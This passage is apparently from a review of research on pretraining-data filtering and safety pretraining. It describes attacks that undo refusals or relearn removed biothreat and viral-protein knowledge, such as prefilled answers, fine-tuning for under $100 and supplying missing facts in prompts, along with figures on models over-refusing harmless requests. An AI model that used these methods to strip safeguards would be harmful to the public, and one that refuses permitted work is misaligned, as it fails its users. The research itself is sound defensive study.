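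A language model then rewrote the texts that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, giving a reason. The researchers also turned these dialogues into moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

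Last, they added a harmfulness tag, a special marker inserted at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length. The model learns to predict the tag near unsafe text, and a search method called SafeBeam uses those predictions during generation. SafeBeam extends several candidate answers at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next. Unlike Korbak's markers, these tags appear only in unsafe text and can come after the unsafe words they mark.

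Attack success is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. All the models had similar post-training, which included refusals, and attack success was then low regardless of their pretraining data. Large differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Such training contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken refusals. Afterward, attack success was 38.8% for the model pretrained on ordinary data and 8.4% for the model with the full set of measures. These figures show how well refusals survive later training, not how often a newly trained assistant refuses. That durability matters if customers adapt a model to their own tasks.

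### What filtering did by itself

Maini and colleagues added their measures one at a time. The table shows attack success after the training on math problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
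| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With harmfulness tags added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, by five points. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never been exposed to them. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the result, because the filtered model averaged 42.7% on nine standard benchmarks and the unfiltered model averaged 42.8%. However, chance differences between training runs could account for some of the safety gap.

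The rewritten text more than offset the increase without restoring the original wording. This is stronger evidence for keeping pages that discuss harmful subjects responsibly, like the topical pages in Mendu's classification, than for keeping abusive text at a reduced weight. None of the models was trained with unsafe text weighted between 0 and 1.

By the paper's own figures, the moral lessons brought the smallest gain of the four additions, although the paper credits them with the largest. The order of the additions also affects these gains. Refusal dialogues and moral lessons came from the same harmful pages, so the model had less left to learn from whichever was added second.

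Adding the tags during pretraining worked much better than adding them only during post-training, which left attack success at about 30%. However, *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam, so part of the last improvement probably comes from the way the model searches for an answer.

### Refusing too much

To check for over-refusal, Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. Yet in the paper's introduction they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

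Li and colleagues got less favorable results in an outside retest, which compared the released model, SafeLM, with a model of the same size and design that they had trained themselves. SafeLM was helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM's strict score was 13.1% and their model's was 27.4%. They attribute SafeLM's lower scores to severe over-refusal of harmless requests. But SafeLM had different post-training and six times as much pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't show that the pretraining measures caused the problem. SafeLM did better on another measure, with its answers beating a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the other model.

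Post-training data alone can cause over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines phrases that a model learns to associate with refusing, such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous but are ordinary database terms. Refusal training usually mixes harmful requests with harmless ones to teach the model the difference. When the harmless ones were about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the models began refusing many harmless requests. Using just 248 harmless examples built around the trigger phrases instead gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Two pretraining policies could therefore look equally prone to over-refusal because of a flaw in their shared post-training.

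### Starting with safe text only

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused Maini's datasets and varied when they introduced them during training. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they switched to a mixture that included the rewritten text, refusals and, in some runs, tagged passages. They made the switch at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Never switching is equivalent to hard removal.

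Before post-training, models that never switched were the most likely to continue harmful prompts, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the least likely. After post-training and further training on math problems, switching at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, switching at the start worked best on both tests. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language first, but that SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tag and unsafe text.

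In the same experiment, linear probes separated safe from harmful web text better in models that switched earlier, slightly so without tags and more so with them. These models also complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, so better recognition didn't come with more over-refusal.

Switching earlier also increased the total amount of safety text, though safety didn't rise steadily with the amount. The study supports the earlier finding that safe text alone is a poor basis for refusal, but it shares several researchers and most of its data with *Safety Pretraining*, so it isn't an independent check.

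*Alignment Pretraining* makes a similar recommendation for text about AI systems that turn against people. It suggests that a model trained only on filtered text probably knows little about the considerations involved in such behavior. It proposes repeating good examples more often, putting discussions of bad behavior in context, and removing only selected material.

### Filtering medicine by document and by token

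Rathi and Radford got a different result with dangerous knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Some models trained on the full dataset. For the others, they filtered out medical documents, masked the loss on medical tokens or removed those tokens.

Deleting whole documents discarded harmless text and left many medical passages behind. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical, while 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Across the thresholds tested, filtering by token harmed a model's predictions about biology less than filtering by document did, for the same harm to its predictions about medicine.

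To measure how much medical ability a filter removed, they asked how little computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. If a filtered model trained with computing power *C* has a medical loss of *L*, and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with only *C*₀, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

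This measure can exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly even if it has learned some facts. But the filtered models also did badly when they wrote free-form answers to consumers' health questions. After token-level filtering, their answers were correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

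### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer other questions normally. The medical questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches, and the others from Alpaca. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions from both sources.

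The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also answered other questions normally. The model trained with document filtering learned poorly to distinguish medical questions from harmless ones and refused both almost equally often.

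Token removal worked better than loss masking, but removing whole documents gave the worst result, so neither softer treatment nor deletion was consistently better. The experiment didn't train any model on medical text at a partial weight, so it doesn't show where soft downweighting would rank.

The size of token removal's advantage depends on the refusal training. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model can't have refused more than half the medical questions, even after being trained to refuse them. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. Document filtering's poor result also depended on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few harmless questions and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones, though token removal was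 still clearly the best.

The harmless questions were also fairly easy to tell apart from the medical ones, because the researchers had removed medical questions from Alpaca. A harder test would use questions close to the boundary, such as ones about pregnancy, childcare or mental illness. The researchers' definition of medicine excluded these topics, so a model should still answer questions about them.

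### Unfamiliar topics and familiar words

Rathi and Radford argue that their result is compatible with the finding that reducing the amount of toxic text in pretraining makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity. A model trained with medical tokens removed only has to detect unfamiliar terms to refuse medical questions. A model trained without toxic documents has still seen most of the words they contain, so it has to recognize toxicity from how those words are used, which is harder without examples.

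Linear probes gave some support to this explanation. Small models with token-level filtering were worse than the unfiltered model at separating medical tokens from others, but the gap closed as models grew. Models with token-level filtering could tell that a text was medical, but they were much worse than either the unfiltered or the document-filtered model at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

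A developer who removed all virology from the training data could probably teach the model to refuse the whole subject. Teaching it to explain vaccines while refusing to help make a virus more dangerous would be harder. The researchers tested this finer distinction only on models with 61 million parameters, the smallest they trained, so larger models might do better.

A refusal based on unfamiliarity is also closer to saying "I don't know" than to judging that a request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares these two kinds of refusal in models trained to do both. Training models to refuse for safety first and for lack of knowledge second made them much less capable and less accurate, while the opposite order preserved their abilities. These models had ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't test Rathi and Radford's explanation,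 but it suggests that developers should measure both kinds of refusal. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about rare hobbies or little-known places, which a test on common questions would miss.

The explanation implies that keeping some examples matters more when the developer wants the model to judge how people use ordinary words, as with threats and insults, than when the developer wants to keep the model from learning a subject with its own vocabulary. But Rathi and Radford didn't filter toxic text, so no experiment has compared the two cases under the same conditions.

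### Wrong labels and late filtering

Token-level filtering needs accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they flipped a share *r* of its decisions at random, which gives a total error rate of

$$0.11\,(1-r)+0.89\,r=0.11+0.78\,r$$

Flipping 5% of the decisions, for instance, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases made less difference.

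A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and filtering more tokens. In models with up to 521 million parameters, filtering more tokens removed more medical ability, and the larger models recovered much of their other ability from the remaining text. But every model became somewhat worse at predicting non-medical text. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are cheaper to collect, filtered only slightly worse.

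When the researchers waited until 40% of the way through training to start masking medical tokens, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. Sam found that a delay can help, but Sam's models were trained only on safe text before the switch, while these models were trained on unfiltered medical text before masking began. Neither experiment supports training on unfiltered harmful text first and filtering it later.

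### When safe text teaches unsafe answers

Careful filtering can still leave a model able to answer harmful questions. Li and colleagues showed this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counts as harmful. After post-training, every model refused such requests when asked directly, so the researchers attacked the models in two ways, by writing the start of the answer and by training the model further on harmless examples.

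| Treatment of the pretraining text | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove statements that answer harmful requests | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite those statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Remove statements that answer harmful requests and insert safety judgments | 7.6% | 2.2% |

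The filtered model could infer the forbidden answers by reversing the safe statements. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented this but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting did worse than removal, the opposite of Maini's result, probably because an attack here succeeds only if the model names the right drug, and the rewritten warnings still named it. Maini's tests counted compliance with harmful requests, which depends more on the model's tendency to refuse than on the facts it has learned.

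The safety judgments in the last row are short notes that mark the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues also inserted them into 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about every hundred words, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when the attacker supplied the first 20 characters of the answer.

| Where the safety judgments appeared | Harmful compliance |
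|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Safety judgments in pretraining had no benefit unless post-training used them too. The model trained on judgments in both stages identified more unsafe answers than the model trained on them only in post-training (91.2% versus 80.4%), but with lower precision (94.9% versus 97.8%). It was also slightly more helpful on harmless requests than the model trained without any judgments.

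This is evidence that examples in pretraining help a model recognize harm, but those examples were labeled. Maini's tags and Korbak's markers also label harmful text, whereas a document downweighted to 0.2 carries no such label. Soft downweighting may therefore keep the examples that help a model recognize harmful material but leave post-training to teach it which material to refuse.

Developers already combine pretraining filters with safety training. Reflection AI filtered Beam's pretraining text, then gave safety training to a separate copy of the pretrained model. It used both that copy and a more capable one to teach the final model. Beam's refusal rates reflect the whole process, so they don't isolate the effect of the filter.

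Pretraining examples may matter less for refusal in larger models. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models trained on safety judgments only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognizing unsafe text, but models also trained on them in pretraining remained ahead at every size. Current assistants are far larger than any of these models, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether the remaining gap closes at their scale.

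## When the aim is that the model should not know

Insults and instructions for making a weapon are both objectionable text, but a developer has a different aim for each. Any model that has learned ordinary language has the words to insult people, so the developer can only make insults unlikely. Explaining how to make a weapon takes specific facts, which a model may lack if it never read them.

Including some objectionable text in pretraining can help a developer control a tendency such as toxicity. In the 4chan experiment, models trained on some toxic text were easier to correct afterward. But including text that contains dangerous knowledge teaches the model the facts that the developer wanted to keep out. Post-training can teach the model to refuse to share them, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train the refusals away.

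The cancellation of weights should help downweighting preserve dangerous knowledge as well as recognition. A technical question about a dangerous pathogen resembles an opening that occurs only in downweighted text, so an ideal model would answer it equally well whether the documents containing the answer had a weight of 1 or 0.01.

### Filtering out biological threats

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning fairly harmless biology facts that resemble those that could help someone make a biological weapon.

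The filter in *Deep Ignorance* started from a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged any document containing two or more of the terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to review the flagged documents and removed only about half of them. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in a summary of the paper that the pipeline screened over 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

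The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about such biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, so they kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they represent an unwanted subject. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

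Filtering was far more durable than circuit breaking. The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

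Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defense the researchers tried. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a company could benefit from this weakness if it keeps its model's parameters private and gives only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

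The team also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the documents on biological threats to include errors, then added the results to the final stage of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess.

### Why the same filter may fail for toxicity

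These results seem to conflict with *Safety Pretraining*, in which removing unsafe text by itself made models slightly less safe. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of those models too, and found that a filtered one did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. To explain the conflict, they argue that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it, but that this applies only to what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can show a propensity without precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and the model can get it only from a small subset of the training documents.

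The conjecture fits the evidence, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. A direct test would remove toxic text and dangerous knowledge from the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way. The claim about knowledge also depends on the subject. In the invented world of drugs and side effects, a filtered model worked out the forbidden answers by reversing safe statements. Filtering probably works best for facts a model can't infer from the remaining text.

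### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a small classifier, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a medium-sized model on the rest. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

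Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=0.33$$

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, code or prose. The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. The experiment did not include fine-tuning attacks.

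On synthetic test documents, a large model following written instructions had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall), 0.96 compared with 0.94 for the small classifier. But when the researchers used the large model to double-check the small classifier's decisions, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

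Chen and colleagues contrast filtering with conditional training, which still teaches a model harmful knowledge that an attacker may be able to extract.

### Protein models that relearned for under $80

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test of filtering on models trained on proteins instead of language. These models learn to predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, much as a language model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their filters ranged from removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

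Filtered models predicted viral proteins worse than unfiltered models at every size, while their loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. The researchers also tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effects. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both groups. The effect of filtering thus grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical experiment.

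The damage from filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it. The largest filtered model ranked mutations in proteins from influenza's family almost as well as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered models were also poor at predicting many viral families, so filtering had little predictive ability to remove.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. The table shows how much computing it took to bring the loss on viral proteins back to the unfiltered model's level. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the costs assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

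| Parameters | Computing to recover, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million or 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Even fine-tuning on permitted data (measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins) closed 63% of the 3-billion-parameter model's original gap in ranking viral mutations. The Wikipedia attack in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, but Wikipedia text has little to do with biological threats, whereas ranking mutations is a similar task for viral and non-viral proteins.

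### Why one filter looked durable and the other did not

Much of the contrast arises because the two papers judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, which fail sooner. Maiwald and colleagues considered the cost of an attack, and estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

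The attacks also used similar amounts of compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the largest protein model needed to recover. But the protein models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens during the attack, about four times as many as the language models. A longer attack on the language models might have produced a similar result.

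The biggest practical difference is access to data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so the researchers reasonably left out the cost of finding them, but good text about biological threats is harder to obtain. *Deep Ignorance* cites a figure of more than $200,000 to build the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless material. Filtering may therefore delay an attacker who lacks the data, but one who has it needs to spend only a little on computing. That cost rose with model size in the protein experiment, though the researchers trained only one model per setting and none larger than 3 billion parameters.

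### How many exposures teach a fact

Soft downweighting can still expose a model to a dangerous fact many times if the fact appears in many documents. If 10,000 documents state the same fact and each has a weight of 0.01, the model gets the equivalent of 100 full exposures in one pass through the data and 200 in two.

Recent measurements suggest that 100 exposures can be enough for a model to learn a fact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and trained models with about 42 million parameters. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) taught invented facts to models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures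 and leveled off near 1,000.

No single number of exposures is a safe limit. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that learned some facts it saw only one to ten times and forgot others it saw more than 1,000 times. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what models learn changes abruptly as the model or the share of factual text grows, and that the threshold frequency depends on model size. A weight that keeps a fact out of a small test model may therefore fail in a large one. The earlier result that a linear formula for a relation appears after 1,000 or more examples doesn't show that 100 exposures are safe, because it uses a stricter test than recalling one fact.

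All these experiments counted exposures at full weight, so the counts apply more directly to sampling than to a scaled loss. Scaling the loss by 0.01 on all 10,000 documents could teach the fact better than 100 full-weight exposures would, because the 10,000 documents state it in more varied ways and Adam may partly cancel the low weight.

Downweighting can remove rare facts while leaving those that many documents repeat. If only 50 of 10,000 downweighted documents contain a particular laboratory detail, a weight of 0.01 reduces its expected exposure to the equivalent of half a document. But a developer seldom knows how often each dangerous fact occurs.

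Imperfect classifiers create the same problem for hard removal. The table assumes 10,000 documents that state the same fact and a single pass.

| Share of the documents flagged | Weight on flagged documents | Effective exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 99% | 0 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 199 |
| 90% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1,090 |

If the filter misses 10% of the documents, lowering the weight of the rest from 0.01 to 0 makes little difference, because most of the model's exposure comes from the missed documents. Finding those documents would reduce exposure more.

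A model's average loss can be a poor measure of what it has learned. Lu and Zhang compared two ways of doing the arithmetic in training and found that one needed 1.52 times as many exposures as the other to teach the same facts, though the final losses differed by only about 2%. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned a dangerous fact should therefore test for it directly.

### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

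Gradient routing lets a developer train a model on dangerous text at full weight and then remove most of what the model learned from it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Labelled text on that subject passes through the whole network, but the software blocks its gradients so that the text mainly changes the set-aside part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

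Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and called their version selective gradient masking. It treats text in one of three ways, depending on its label.

| Label | Set-aside parameters during prediction | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Active | Only the set-aside ones |
| Harmless | Switched off | All the others |
| Uncertain | Active | All |

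If θ_d stands for the set-aside parameters, θ_r for the rest and η for the learning rate, a step of plain gradient descent on a dangerous text with loss ℓ is

$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_d},\qquad \theta_r\leftarrow\theta_r$$

During training, the developer switches off the set-aside parameters, θ_d, on harmless text so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. At the end, the developer sets θ_d to zero. Cloud's original version blocked gradients as they flowed backward through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other parameters. Shilov's version computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

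The method's main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the set-aside parameters have learned about a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text on that subject. This leaves less error for the other parameters to correct, so those parameters learn less about it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one demonstration, they confined the learning of the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not labelled.

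Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Each missed token in effect counted as about 0.007 of a token, whereas a missed token counts in full under filtering. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

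They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, this model was worse at biology than one trained without biology articles, and worse than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. It took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as the model trained without all four subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after pretraining needed only 13 million. Removing biology this way took about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

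Deletion can do more damage in a less careful setup. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the set-aside part badly hurt predictions of both virology and ordinary web text. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology documents, its loss on virology was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on web text.

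In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. A developer can then use one training run to produce a restricted model for the public and fuller versions for trusted users. To measure what remained after deletion, they calculated the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss on the removed subject. With every document labelled, the method closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With only half the documents labelled, the share was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Both figures are high, so neither method is likely to remove most of the ability if a developer can label only half the dangerous text.

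These experiments relied mainly on prediction loss and did not test whether the models could still recognize or refuse requests about the deleted subject. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still give their models the missing information in the prompt, a weakness found in *Deep Ignorance*.

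## Low-quality text as a separate case

Quality and toxicity filters target different kinds of text. A toxicity filter may remove a well-written novel because it is full of slurs, yet keep a spam page that contains nothing offensive. In early experiments, Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters improved their models on most tasks, while toxicity filters made most results worse.

Developers downweight toxic text to change what the model writes, but they filter low-quality text mainly because it wastes computing power. Each garbled page takes up training time that a better page could have used. How much low-quality text to keep therefore depends on how much good text and computing power the developer has.

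### Sampling by quality or taking only the best

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, ran an early direct test of soft against hard selection. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better written, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value or required more expertise, using 250,000 pairs for each question. In a trial on ten documents, these comparisons matched the researchers' own ranking better than scores for single documents did (a rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.61). A smaller model then learned to give each text a rating *s*, such that the probability of text B beating text A is

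$$p_{B\succ A}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

A text rated one point higher should win 73% of comparisons.

Wettig and colleagues rated 260 billion tokens of text, selected 30 billion and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They drew documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the ratings affect selection. Near 0, the formula selects only the top-rated documents, which is hard removal of the rest. At very high temperatures, it selects at random. In between, it softly downweights low-rated documents by sampling them less often, and τ plays the same role as β in Korbak's reward-weighted regression. The table shows each document's chance of selection if the ratings, which the researchers rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, follow a bell curve.

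| Rating | Top-rated only | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above average | 100% | 45% | 26% | 11.5% |
| 1 above average | 0% | 20% | 17% | 11.5% |
| Average | 0% | 8% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 1 below average | 0% | 3% | 6% | 11.5% |
| 2 below average | 0% | 1% | 4% | 11.5% |

The next table compares the resulting models by their average score on ten tasks and their perplexity on new text from the same corpus.

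| Selected for | Score, top-rated only | Score, τ = 2 | Perplexity, top-rated only | Perplexity, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |

Random selection scored 44.9, with a perplexity of 8.96. Sampling beat taking the top-rated documents for three of the four qualities and tied for educational value, the most useful quality. But every model trained only on top-rated text did worse than random selection on at least one task, while the model trained on text sampled by educational value did better on all ten. That model also roughly matched one trained on a randomly selected dataset that was 50% larger.

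The gap in perplexity is weaker evidence, because the test text was a cross-section of the whole corpus and a model trained on a narrow part of the corpus was bound to predict it worse. Small differences in the scores may also be noise. When the researchers ordered randomly selected training text by the expertise it required, the average score rose by 0.6 points with the easy text first and by 0.5 points with the hard text first.

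*Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) reports a similar result for a different score, which measures how strongly a training example affects the model's prediction of that example. Reweighting text by this score worked better than filtering by it or sampling at random.

Quality ratings have their own biases. Some pages about schools were rated highly even though they taught nothing, much as toxicity filters flag pages that only discuss abuse. Wettig and colleagues also applied their method to a collection of personal and business web pages, sampling 10% of them at a temperature of 2. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Taking only the top-rated pages made such gaps much larger.

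### When unfiltered text catches up

With enough computing power, even the text that quality filters discard can help. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took random samples of Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions. They looked for the lowest loss each version could reach regardless of how much compute it took, so they often trained for many passes over the same data.

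The table shows what five filters left of the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens. The last column shows how many passes a model makes over the remaining text if it trains on 10 billion tokens.

| Filter | Share left | Tokens left | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Pages need at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Pages must not repeat themselves too much | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
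| Pages must be in English | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 710 |

The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the first four filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers measured loss on C4 and two collections of educational text, so the result doesn't depend on testing the models on messy pages.

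Repetition is a large part of the explanation. A strict filter leaves so little text that a long training run has to reuse it many times, and earlier research cited by Mohri and colleagues found that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. After that, a model can learn more from a mediocre page it hasn't seen than from another pass over a good one. To check whether the strictest filter had left too little text, the researchers increased its output to 100 million tokens, about seven times the normal amount. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with enough training, though it was almost seven times as large as the expanded filtered set.

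Larger samples of unfiltered web text need more training before they beat RefinedWeb. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the computing rises from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to 6 × 10²⁰, or 150 times as much for 15 times the text. Larger models needed fewer passes.

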